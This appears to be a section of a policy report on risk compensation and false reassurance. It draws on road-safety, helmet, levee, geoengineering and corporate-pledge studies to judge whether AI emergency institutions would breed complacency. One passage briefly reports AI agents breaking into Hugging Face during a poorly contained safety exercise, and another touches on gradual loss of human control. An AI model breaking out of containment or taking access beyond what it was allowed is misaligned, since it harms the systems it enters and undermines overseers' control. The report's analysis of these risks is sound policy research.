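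The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, on his website Science Serving Society, starts from the engineering estimate, meaning the reduction in harm that a measure would bring if everyone behaved as before. Evans then uses a feedback number, *f*, to describe how much behaviour changes the result:

actual reduction = (1 + *f*) × engineering reduction

Suppose airbags would cut deaths by 25% if nobody drove differently. If riskier driving cancels 40% of that benefit (*f* = −0.4), the actual cut is 15%. If it cancels the whole benefit (*f* = −1), deaths don't change, and if *f* is −1.2, deaths rise by 5%. *f* can also be positive, for example if fastening a seat belt reminds drivers that they might crash. Most arguments about risk compensation are about whether *f* is slightly below zero or close to −1.

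### Peltzman and car safety

In the 1960s the United States began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that these rules had not reduced the death rate on the roads. He used accident figures from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died without the rules, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. Actual deaths were no lower than his projection. More of the victims were pedestrians, and there were more accidents that damaged only property.

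Peltzman argued that drivers trade off safety against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safer car makes speed less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it. This theory implies that drivers will give up some of the added safety, but not how much. His claim that they gave up all of it came from his data.

Later researchers found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the figures to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as truck traffic and the weight of cars. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs that prevent HIV infection, describes Peltzman's results as since proved wrong. That is a fair description of his estimate of a complete offset, but several of the studies that Vrolix reviews still found a partial one.

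Seat-belt laws are a good test because they affect people inside and outside the car differently. After Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They warned that the increases might have other causes. Evans and Graham (1991) found a similar pattern in the 50 American states between 1975 and 1987. Belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, but cyclist deaths rose by 14.3% in states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else.

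These percentages apply to groups of different sizes. In a hypothetical country where 1,000 drivers, 500 pedestrians and 100 cyclists die each year, the British percentages would mean 230 fewer driver deaths, 39 more pedestrian deaths and 13 more cyclist deaths. Belts would still save about 178 lives a year, and *f* would be about −0.23, but the extra deaths would be among pedestrians and cyclists, whom the belts don't protect.

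Direct observation of drivers gives mixed results. Researchers who watched traffic in Newfoundland before and after its seat belt law, with Nova Scotia as a comparison, found no sign that drivers went faster or followed more closely. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who never normally wore belts put them on at the researchers' request, then drove faster, kept closer to the car in front and braked later. Both results could be right, since people who normally go without belts are unlikely to be typical drivers.

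The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He thought people adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches a personal target, so a safety measure has no lasting effect unless it changes that target. His supporters cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their old level within about a year. The Swedish case shows that people adjust to how dangerous a road feels, but not that they have a fixed target. Wilde also never explained how to measure the target. Evans and Graham rejected the theory because belt laws saved roughly as many occupants as engineers had predicted.

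### When people compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarises:

- People notice the measure.
- It affects them, either physically or by changing how much danger they feel.
- They have a motive to behave differently, such as wanting to arrive earlier.
- They are free to do so, because nobody controls their behaviour closely.

If any of these is missing, people are unlikely to compensate. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. Drivers feel the difference in the brakes whenever they use them, but they learn how well the windscreen works only in a crash.

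Lund and O'Neil (1986) suggested that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that limit injuries, and several later studies that Vrolix reviews support this. Drivers get constant feedback from whatever helps them avoid a crash, and almost none from an airbag. An AI crisis response body is more like an airbag, since it starts work after something has gone wrong and does nothing noticeable on an ordinary day. The evidence from roads therefore suggests that people would compensate for it only weakly.

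### Helmets and masks

Bicycle helmets are a popular example of risk compensation, but the evidence that they make cyclists take more risks is poor. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), and 18 did not support the idea, while only two clearly did. Individual results also conflict, as *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) notes. In one study helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, while in another men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. Surveys that compare people who always wear a helmet with people who never do are also a weak test, because cyclists who plan to ride in heavy traffic have more reason to buy one.

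*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) comes closer to the evidence that critics of AI emergency institutions need. In this laboratory experiment, participants wore an eye-tracking device mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and thought the headgear was only there to hold the device. Those in helmets took more risks on a computer task, although a helmet could not protect them from losing. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety, which made them bolder in general.

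This is one of the few findings in which protection against one danger made people less careful about another. If the effect were real and strong, reading about an AI hotline might make officials more relaxed about wages as well as accidents. But the finding comes from a single small study, and many psychologists have failed to replicate experiments on this kind of unconscious influence. The study also measured scores on a computer game, which are very different from decisions about labour law.

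Masks raised the same question during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some health officials hesitated to recommend them partly because wearers might stop washing their hands or keeping their distance. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau looked at six community mask trials that had also recorded hand washing. Mask groups did not wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two they reported washing more. The researchers concluded that belief in risk compensation was a bigger threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because it could delay useful protection. However, none of the trials was designed to study risk compensation, and several relied on self-reported habits.

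Later work on distance is less one-sided. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people stand closer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation is "at best partial". In the terms used for cars, *f* was between zero and −1. Mantzari and her colleagues' warning also applies to AI, because a government that refused to set up a hotline for fear of complacency would give up a definite benefit to avoid an effect that researchers often fail to find.

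### Building behind levees

The evidence is stronger for levees, the embankments that keep rivers off low-lying land. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that people cause most flood losses by building where rivers flood. White and his colleagues later found that American towns had kept building on flood plains after the federal government began a large flood-defence programme in 1936. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

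New building behind a levee can use up the levee's benefit. Suppose a river floods 1,000 houses once every 20 years on average, causing $100,000 of damage to each. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A levee that holds back all but a once-in-100-years flood reduces this to $1 million. If builders then add 4,000 houses, the expected loss is back to $5 million a year, and the big flood will cost $500 million instead of $100 million.

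New Orleans is the best-known case. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006), the planning scholar Raymond Burby described how Congress approved a new levee system there after a hurricane in 1965. The Army Corps of Engineers attributed 79% of the project's expected benefits to new development that the levees would make possible. Suburbs spread over the protected land, and Katrina flooded them when the defences failed in 2005. The levee effect isn't always a mistake, though, because this building was part of the plan and the people who moved in gained homes and jobs.

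People who buy houses behind levees often misjudge the risk. Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed homeowners in a new subdivision in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, behind a levee built to withstand a once-in-100-years flood. Most were well educated but did not understand that they could still be flooded, which is a clear case of false reassurance. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 26% over a 30-year mortgage.

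Levees show the effect more clearly than helmets do, for several reasons. A cyclist who compensates saves a few minutes, while a builder can make a large profit from cheap, flat land beside a town. Levees are easy to see, and they stop the small floods that used to remind residents of the danger. Losses also fall partly on others, because the builder has sold the houses by the time the river rises, and governments often help flood victims. Risk compensation and moral hazard therefore both encourage building behind levees.

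Small decisions to build add up because a house stays where it is for a century, whereas a cyclist chooses a speed on each trip. Researchers can also count houses on a map, but they have to infer caution from speed or questionnaires. Some of the evidence may still exaggerate the effect of levees, because growing towns are more likely to get them and would have added houses anyway.

The levee example is a better warning for AI than the helmet example, although it suggests a different danger from the one critics usually describe. Just as people build houses behind a levee, hospitals, banks and power companies might come to depend on AI systems because a response team exists to deal with failures. Each decision might be reasonable, and small failures would become rarer as the team improved, but over twenty years a country could become much more exposed to a failure too large for the team to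 handle. That exposure would itself be a slow harm, and some of the loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen the same way.

### A back-up plan for the climate

The most direct research on whether a back-up plan weakens prevention concerns solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management. The idea is to reflect some sunlight away from the Earth, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. This might lower temperatures quickly and fairly cheaply, but it would not remove carbon dioxide from the air or stop the oceans becoming more acidic. Many critics fear that even discussing it will reduce support for cutting emissions.

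Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, relay the legal scholar Albert Lin's analogy between geoengineering research and insurance. The government that does the research is like an insurer, the research is like a policy, and the public is like a customer who takes less care once insured. The comparison is loose, because citizens would still live with any damage. Merk and Wagner (2022), in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*, call moral hazard a misnomer in this context and mention risk compensation as a better description.

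Geoengineering is a close parallel to AI emergency institutions. In both cases governments prepare for a failure of prevention, and critics worry that the preparation will make failure more likely. But geoengineering and emissions cuts both reduce warming, so someone could sensibly treat one as a partial replacement for the other, whereas an AI hotline can't replace protection for wages. The temptation to substitute should therefore be stronger for the climate, and if people resist it there, that is some reassurance about AI.

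### Adverts on Facebook

Merk and Wagner ran three experiments in 2018 and 2019 with about 340,000 Facebook users in the United States. A large environmental organisation, which remained anonymous, let them place adverts in its name. Each user saw at most one advert, about cutting emissions, solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers measured whether the user then "liked" the organisation's page or signed up for its newsletter.

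The first experiment reached 171,607 users, of whom 1.88% liked the page. Users responded about as often to adverts presenting geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy or as a quick technical fix as they did to similar adverts that didn't mention it. Responses differed only for an aggressive message attacking oil companies for making excuses, and only among users interested in the environment. Among these users, mentioning geoengineering in that message raised the share of conservatives who liked the page by 0.61 percentage points and lowered the share of liberals by 0.74. Merk and Wagner attribute this to the version without geoengineering, which pleased liberals and annoyed conservatives.

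The newsletter experiment, with about 91,000 users, is harder to describe as a null result. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after an advert about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% to 1.32% after one about geoengineering or carbon removal, a drop of 36% to 57%. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, but showed no clear change among conservatives.

Even so, the fall doesn't look like complacency. The largest drop among liberals followed an advert that told readers *not* to let solar geoengineering distract them and asked for help with reducing emissions. Complacent readers would have been more likely to respond to the advert that recommended geoengineering instead of emissions cuts, but fewer liberals responded to that advert than to the plain one. Perhaps mentioning an unfamiliar technology made the advert less appealing. The last experiment, which used the same messages to ask about 82,000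 users for likes, had mixed results.

The large sample makes these experiments good at detecting small differences, but liking a post takes almost no effort and is weak evidence of how someone votes. Merk and Wagner acknowledge that a Facebook experiment mainly tests behaviour on Facebook.

### Real money and a hidden purpose

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to fix several weaknesses of earlier studies. In March 2022 they recruited 2,500 Americans online and kept the 2,284 who passed checks on attention and understanding. The participants read short texts on several current topics, so they couldn't tell that the study was about the climate. Only one text differed between groups. It covered climate change and solar geoengineering for 910 people, climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions for 678, and racism for 696.

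Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then give the money to a charity. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo recorded how many chose a climate charity, how much they gave and whether they clicked a link to a climate petition. They also asked participants about their support for a carbon tax and their plans to cut personal emissions, and offered small payments designed to reward honest answers.

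| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering group and the group that read about racism was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. These ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in giving to the climate charity, and of more than about 0.2 points on the two five-point scales.

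These limits are wider than they sound. About 15% of people gave to the climate charity, and the test could not rule out a fall of 4 percentage points, which would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors. Two-tenths of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 equals about 5 points out of 100, whereas the average fell by at most one point in the invented example of the 1,000 people and the AI crisis body. The study is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. The sample was also much more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole.

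### A game with a second chance

Opinion surveys measure people's views individually, but governments respond to each other. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on this kind of interaction, in which 120 students at Appalachian State University played an online game for money in groups of three. Each player received 100 units of play money per round and could spend some on mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses from a coming disaster. The groups changed after each of the 15 rounds, and players could not talk to each other.

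All the students played the same game for the first five rounds and spent about 48 units a round on average. From the sixth round, 57 of them could also choose a level of geoengineering at no cost, after seeing how much their group had spent on mitigation. The highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group, and either too much or too little geoengineering caused losses. The other 63 students continued without this option.

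Players who had geoengineering as a backup spent more on prevention than players who didn't, averaging 41.0 units a round against 32.6. They probably feared that other players would use too much of it. Groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, usually because the player who wanted the most set the level for everybody. A player could reduce that risk by spending more on prevention, which left less need for geoengineering.

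The result depends on a back-up plan that can hurt people and that somebody else can trigger. A phone line between Washington and Beijing has neither feature, but a crisis response body with the power to shut down data centres has both, at least from a developer's point of view. Developers might therefore take more care to avoid its intervention. This is only an inference from a student game, but it suggests that a response body's powers could matter more than its existence.

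### Information about the danger

A survey experiment published in 2025 separated the effect of hearing about geoengineering from the effect of hearing about cutting emissions. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans online. After all respondents had read an explanation of global warming, the researchers randomly assigned them to read nothing more, a message about cutting emissions, a balanced message about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, or both messages.

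The main outcome was average support for eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. Neither message changed it significantly. Support was slightly higher (by 0.053 standard deviations) among people who read both messages than among those who read neither, but this could easily have been chance.

The geoengineering message had clearer effects on beliefs. People who read it were less confident that technology would solve global warming without large cuts in emissions (by 0.144 standard deviations) and agreed more strongly that without cuts the world might have to use unproven and harmful technologies (by 0.195 standard deviations). Both effects are the opposite of what we would expect if the back-up plan had reassured people. Respondents seem to have taken it as a sign of how bad things could get, but this did not change which policies they supported.

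### Why the results differ

Some experiments did find that information about a back-up plan weakened support for prevention. Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that reading about geoengineering could reduce Americans' support for cutting emissions. The size of the effect depended on the description, and the clearest drop followed a very optimistic text suggesting that little else would be needed. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) reported that learning about carbon removal could lower support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening.

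Other researchers found the reverse, or no effect. In an experiment, Merk and two colleagues let about 650 Germans spend their own money on offsetting emissions, and those who had read about geoengineering spent more. Another American survey found higher support for a carbon tax among people given similar information. Fairbrother (2016) found that such information had no effect on British people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

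These differences may arise because back-up plans that sound frightening or unreliable remind people of the danger, while those that sound like complete solutions let people stop worrying. Most of the experiments that found no effect used balanced texts, which may have produced a little of each reaction. For AI, this makes the way officials describe an institution at least as important as the institution itself. A hotline sounds much less alarming than spraying acid into the sky, so even a balanced description of one may not frighten people the way balanced descriptions of geoengineering do. The climate experiments are therefore less reassuring when applied to AI.

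Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran a climate disaster game in which some people played citizens and others played policymakers. The citizens did not relax when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers expected them to. Officials who overestimate complacency in this way might reject a useful back-up plan.

Experience with real policies is harder to interpret. In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker point to Britain, whose government received a major report on geoengineering in 2009 and then funded three research projects. British carbon emissions fell by more than 30% over the following years, and in 2019 the country set a legally binding net-zero target. Bodansky and Parker support more research but admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done without the research it funded.

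Their other case is more useful for AI. Scientists once hoped that adding iron to the oceans would make algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. More than a dozen trials at sea raised doubts that this would work, and policymakers turned to other methods. Bodansky and Parker argue that a ban on trials would have left people believing in an untested solution. Similarly, regular public drills of an AI hotline might reduce false reassurance by showing where it fails.

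### Who could compensate for an AI emergency institution

Hedlund's conditions give different answers for the public, officials and developers:

| Condition | Public | Officials | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the institution | Rarely | Yes, they pay for it | Yes, they file reports to it |
| Feel its effect | Through the news, if at all | In drills and crises | Paperwork now, possible help later |
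| Have a motive to take more risk | Weak | Growth, savings, rivalry with other countries | Releasing a model before competitors do |
| Are free to do so | Yes, but each person has little influence | Mostly | Depends on the law where they operate |

Most members of the public already do nothing about AI risk, so they can't do much less, although they could use AI tools more carelessly or stop supporting stricter rules. It would be more dangerous if they took the absence of a warning from an AI crisis body as proof that all is well. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* considers a similar problem with search engines that could detect signs of illness in what users type. Users might assume that the system would warn them if they were ill, and so not see a doctor when they should. The article offers no data on this.

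Officials meet the conditions better. They could postpone compulsory testing of new models, approve AI for public services sooner, or move staff from prevention to response. Each of these would save money or please industry, and officials could defend it by pointing to the response body. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* makes a similar point about geoengineering, which powerful actors could treat as a reason to slow emissions cuts. The survey experiments can't test this because they study ordinary people. Merk and Wagner, however, mention a survey in which laypeople showed signs of moral hazard and geoengineering experts did not. A finance minister is probably closer to a layperson than to an expert on AI or geoengineering.

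AI developers have the strongest motive to take more risk, and in the United States few binding rules limit how much they take. Whether an emergency institution adds to that motive depends partly on whether it reduces the developer's own losses. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million a year on better containment, which would halve the annual chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. If an incident would cost the company $120 million without a response body, the containment would save it an average of $6 million a year, more than it costs. If a government team could limit the company's loss to $40 million, the average saving would fall to $2 million a year. A company that considered only its own finances would then not buy the containment, even if its managers judged the team's abilities correctly.

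Insurers deal with moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. A government could do the same by charging the developer for the response. If the response team costs $200 million per incident and the company has to pay, the saving from better containment rises to $12 million a year, and the company has a strong reason to buy it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how heavily a response body's effect on developers depends on who pays for it.

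Unlike insurance, notification protocols may make developers more careful. A company that must report an incident within 15 days faces questions from regulators, and possibly from journalists and investors, that it could otherwise have avoided, so an incident does it more harm. A hotline between governments changes almost nothing about how an incident would affect a developer, so it gives the developer very little reason to take more or less risk.

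None of the work on AI hotlines, reporting rules and crisis planning discussed so far documents a developer or government that took more risk because a response body existed. Developers did take serious risks in 2026. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a badly contained safety exercise. But competition and poor engineering explain that without assuming that OpenAI expected a response body to step in. Zhang and colleagues found that China's preventive rules lag behind its emergency planning. That gap is consistent with risk compensation by officials, but also with a government that added AI to its existing emergency system and has not yet done the harder work of prevention.

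The absence of evidence of false reassurance means little so far, because most of these institutions are less than two years old, and houses took decades to fill the land behind levees. California's reporting law, which has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, offers one chance to look for an effect. Researchers could compare those developers with companies just below the law's threshold on how long they test a model before release and how many people they employ on containment. They would need the companies' internal records, because a developer that had cut its safety testing would have no reason to announce it.

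## Whether visible action lowers demand for regulation

Several teams have tested whether people ask for less protection once they hear that somebody is acting on a problem. They studied voluntary company pledges and small steps that households take for the climate. None of the experiments concern AI, but they come closest to testing the critics' third claim, that people worry less about a risk, or do less about it, when they think someone is handling it.

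### Industry pledges and support for bans

Companies sometimes go further than the law requires, for example by recycling more plastic. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, suspected that they do this partly as a political tactic, because a modest voluntary rule might persuade people that a strict compulsory one is unnecessary.

The researchers asked Americans whether the government should adopt a strict environmental measure, such as banning plastic containers for food and drink, and gave an argument for each side. The six issues also included tuna fishing, fuel efficiency and insecticides that may kill bees. The researchers then asked people to suppose that companies had made a pledge, and repeated the question. The pledge was either demanding (for plastic, 70% recycled content) or weak (30%), and either every company in the industry joined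 or only half did. Finally, each person considered the same pledge with the other share of the industry taking part.

The *Supporting Information* (2018) published with the article lists the five samples that Malhotra and colleagues surveyed: 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society (an American bird conservation organisation), 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition, 1,708 adults chosen to resemble the US population, and two groups of government officials, one of 923 and one of 608.

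The table shows how much support for the strict measure changed in the two groups of activists, in points out of 100. The ranges cover the first, second and third issue that each person considered.

| Pledge | Audubon supporters | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, demanding | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| Whole industry, weak | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the industry, demanding | −2 to −3 | −1 |
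| Half the industry, weak | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

The number of companies mattered much more than the strength of the pledge. A weak pledge by the whole industry cut activists' support by at least half as much as a demanding one did. Voters and officials also became less keen on strict rules. Malhotra (2019) reported that in the researchers' simulations of the political consequences, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak pledge, and 4% when it made a demanding one. He concluded that greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is, may work if a whole industry does it.

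Some of this lost support was reasonable. One of the strict measures would have required new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon. Suppose the average new car would otherwise get 39, and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. The rule would save about 108 gallons a year. A voluntary standard of 50 would save 68 of those, so a sensible person might decide the rule was no longer worth its cost. A voluntary standard of 40, the weak pledge in the experiment, would save only 8. Yet across the six issues, weak pledges by a whole industry still lowered activists' support by 10 to 16 points. At least part of that drop looks like false reassurance, although the weak pledges on some other issues, such as leaving 20% of tuna waters unfished, would have achieved more.

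The table probably understates the effect of a pledge by half the industry, because many people judged it after seeing one by the whole industry. When the researchers looked only at the first scenario that Audubon supporters saw, a half-industry pledge lowered support by 6 to 8 points. This is relevant to AI because people usually hear about one measure at a time. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, the three researchers reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published article they wrote that the effect was strongest in that case.

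The officials' answers matter most for the false reassurance argument, because officials may notice an AI emergency institution when the public doesn't. But only about 9% of the officials the researchers emailed completed the first survey, and 6% the second. At least three-quarters of respondents worked in local government, often as council members or mayors. The effect in the first sample did not differ much between levels of government, but that sample had only about 100 federal respondents, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

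### Coca-Cola's bottles and Walmart's bees

Unlike Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about imaginary pledges, Kim, Macey and Underhill tested real ones in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation*. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for companies' efforts in those areas. They registered their plans in advance and recruited more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the US population.

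In their first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported, or opposed, a proposed law requiring a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Both statements were true, since Coca-Cola has taken different positions in different places. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. It improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company's support or opposition more persuasive.

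Kim and colleagues designed the second experiment to make pledges as likely as possible to change people's minds. They chose insecticides that harm bees because fewer people have firm views on the subject, and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read marketing material about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth endorsed. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read the material than among those who hadn't, and it rose about 5 points when the researchers compared each person's answers before and after reading. The second figure may be larger because people who answer the same question twice can see what changed in between, and may feel they ought to react.

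The team also repeated the earlier design, in which the whole industry makes a pledge, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check, which tests whether people absorbed what the experiment told them, support fell by less than 2 points, and that result was only marginally significant. This subgroup matters because a pledge can only reassure people who take it in, but the fall was far smaller than the falls among activists in the original study.

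The difference may come partly from who took part, since the largest comparable published falls in demand for regulation are among people who already cared about the environment. By the time of the later study, many participants may also have assumed that companies were making voluntary efforts, which are often in the news, and so learned nothing from the scenario. The later result deserves more weight for the general public, because Kim and colleagues looked hard for an effect in a representative sample. They did not survey activists or officials, so they have not overturned the earlier findings about those groups.

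### Two beliefs that pull against each other

Kim and colleagues measured participants' beliefs as well as their support for regulation. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. This is the reassurance that critics of emergency institutions describe. Readers also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules, and people who thought that supported regulation more. This is a form of crowding in, because one measure made another look more achievable. The two effects largely cancelled out, leaving a small rise in support for regulation.

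The evidence that the material changed people's beliefs is stronger than the evidence that those beliefs changed their support for regulation, because the researchers could randomise only what people read. People who dislike regulation may be more willing to say that a problem is being fixed, in which case their opinion would be causing the belief rather than the other way around.

Crowding in also appeared in an earlier paper, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019), which reported two studies on company decisions such as selling cage-free eggs. The paper proposed that such decisions might lead people to conclude that business was managing the problem and no law was needed, or to realise for the first time that the problem needed a law. Announcements of new company practices could increase support for a law requiring them, but the effect depended on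 people's politics. Kim and colleagues, apparently describing this work, call it a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. A plausible reason is that conservatives trust companies more than they trust campaigners, so a company's decision persuades them that the change is affordable.

### Exposing an empty promise

If reassurance lowers demand for regulation, exposing an empty promise should raise that demand. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure. Another read a flattering account of how supermarkets were cutting plastic packaging or how car importers were reducing emissions. The rest read the same account, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of exaggeration.

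The accusation that companies were misleading people lowered agreement that the voluntary measures were effective by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale, compared with the neutral text. But it did not significantly change support for compulsory reporting or for laws to cut plastic and emissions.

The flattering account had even less effect. Readers rated companies' efforts more highly but were no more convinced that the measures substantially reduced environmental harm. Because the account didn't reassure them, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people are reassured. It also can't rule out a moderate effect. Support for making retailers report on plastic was 0.22 points lower among people who had read only the flattering account, and given the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of half a point to a very slight rise.

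People reacted differently according to their politics. Among respondents on the left and those with strong environmental views, the companies' account lowered support for government action, and the accusation brought it back to roughly where it would have been without the account. On the right, support rose slightly, though not significantly, after the account alone. Kolcava did not randomise people's politics, and somebody who already gives a law the highest rating can only lower it. Still, a reassuring average could mislead, because left-leaning and environmentally minded people supply much of the pressure for environmental laws. Malhotra and colleagues also found large falls in support among activists.

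People who read the supermarkets' account thought consumers had less responsibility for the plastic problem, by 0.31 points. This small finding points to another kind of reassurance. Readers may have felt freer to leave the matter to the shops while still wanting the same laws, a change that a poll on legislation would not detect.

### Small steps for the climate

People's own actions can also reassure them. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to list what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and they were then less likely than others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel argued that thinking about their own efforts made people feel that the country had made enough progress. He suspected that the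 same happens with disease prevention, inequality and homelessness, but his experiments did not test this.

Governments can have a similar effect by offering a painless policy. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), one of them with people involved in policymaking. The painless policy was a "nudge", which changes how a choice is presented but leaves everyone free to choose. Households would receive renewable electricity unless they opted out. Offering this nudge reduced support for a carbon tax, which would cut emissions much more. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax, support for the tax recovered without making the nudge less popular.

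That result is useful to a government that wants to announce an AI hotline without misleading people. It suggests that officials could state the hotline's limits plainly without making it less popular. After reviewing such experiments, Raimi (2021) makes a related recommendation in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. "A first step on AI risk" would be a safer headline than "AI safety deal reached", provided that further steps were planned.

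Thinking about one's own efforts does not always crowd out support for policy. *Moderating spillover* describes research in which reflecting on one's own green behaviour reduced support for climate policy only when the researchers described the costs as falling on individuals rather than industry, and even then only for certain kinds of reflection. An AI hotline might therefore weaken support for a tax on AI companies less than support for a tax that workers had to pay for their own retraining.

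*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) compares how reading about individual action on a problem affects support for policy on that problem and on a different one, which is the comparison critics of AI hotlines most need. Researchers in New Zealand surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties, some of whom first read about how individuals can help the climate by saving energy and reducing waste. All of them then gave their views on two government policies, raising petrol and diesel prices and controlling pests to protect native species. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, reading about individual action reduced support for climate policy, and was more likely to do so than to reduce support for biodiversity policy.

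This suggests that reassurance about one problem spreads only weakly to another, even within the same broad subject. But the two policies also affect rural households differently. Higher fuel prices make every trip to town more expensive, while pest control might even help these households. People may have used their own good deeds as an excuse to reject only the policy that would have hurt them.

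### From company pledges to AI hotlines

The closest AI counterpart to the pledges in these experiments is the White House Accord, which six large developers signed in September 2026. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, the accord would reduce demand for binding rules most among people who think those six are the whole industry. Commentators who mocked the accord did roughly what Kolcava's magazine article did. The Swiss evidence suggests they may have damaged trust in the companies without making many more people want a law.

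A hotline or a crisis response body differs from a pledge because a government runs it. Government regulation is still an obvious next step after a company acts, but when a government acts, people may think they already have the regulation they wanted, which would make reassurance stronger. The belief that offset reassurance in Kim and colleagues' experiment might also be weaker, since a phone line between Washington and Beijing isn't evidence of whether AI companies would accept new rules. On the other hand, any agreement on AI between two rival governments could make further agreements look more feasible. The experiments on companies aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

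The other difference, which also separates hotlines from geoengineering, is that a hotline can't substitute for wage protection, whereas a company that recycles more plastic has done part of what a plastic ban would do. A hotline should therefore lead fewer people to stop asking for wage protection, and the New Zealand result fits this. Kim and colleagues found that pledges on the same problem lowered demand for regulation by 2 points or less. The fall among the general public should be smaller for hotlines, unless people lump accidents and lost wages together as "AI risk".

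The effect could be larger because few people have settled views on how the law should deal with AI's effect on wages, and unsettled views are easier to change. Kim and colleagues chose to study insecticides for that reason. The effect could also be larger because it extends to people who care about the subject. Audubon supporters cared about wildlife, but weak pledges still lowered their support for strict rules by 13 points or more. AI campaigners might not trust a hotline to protect the economy, but nobody has tested this.

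### An experiment on an AI hotline

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested whether AI safety pledges, government safety institutes or AI laws reduce support for further regulation, and none that studied an AI emergency institution.

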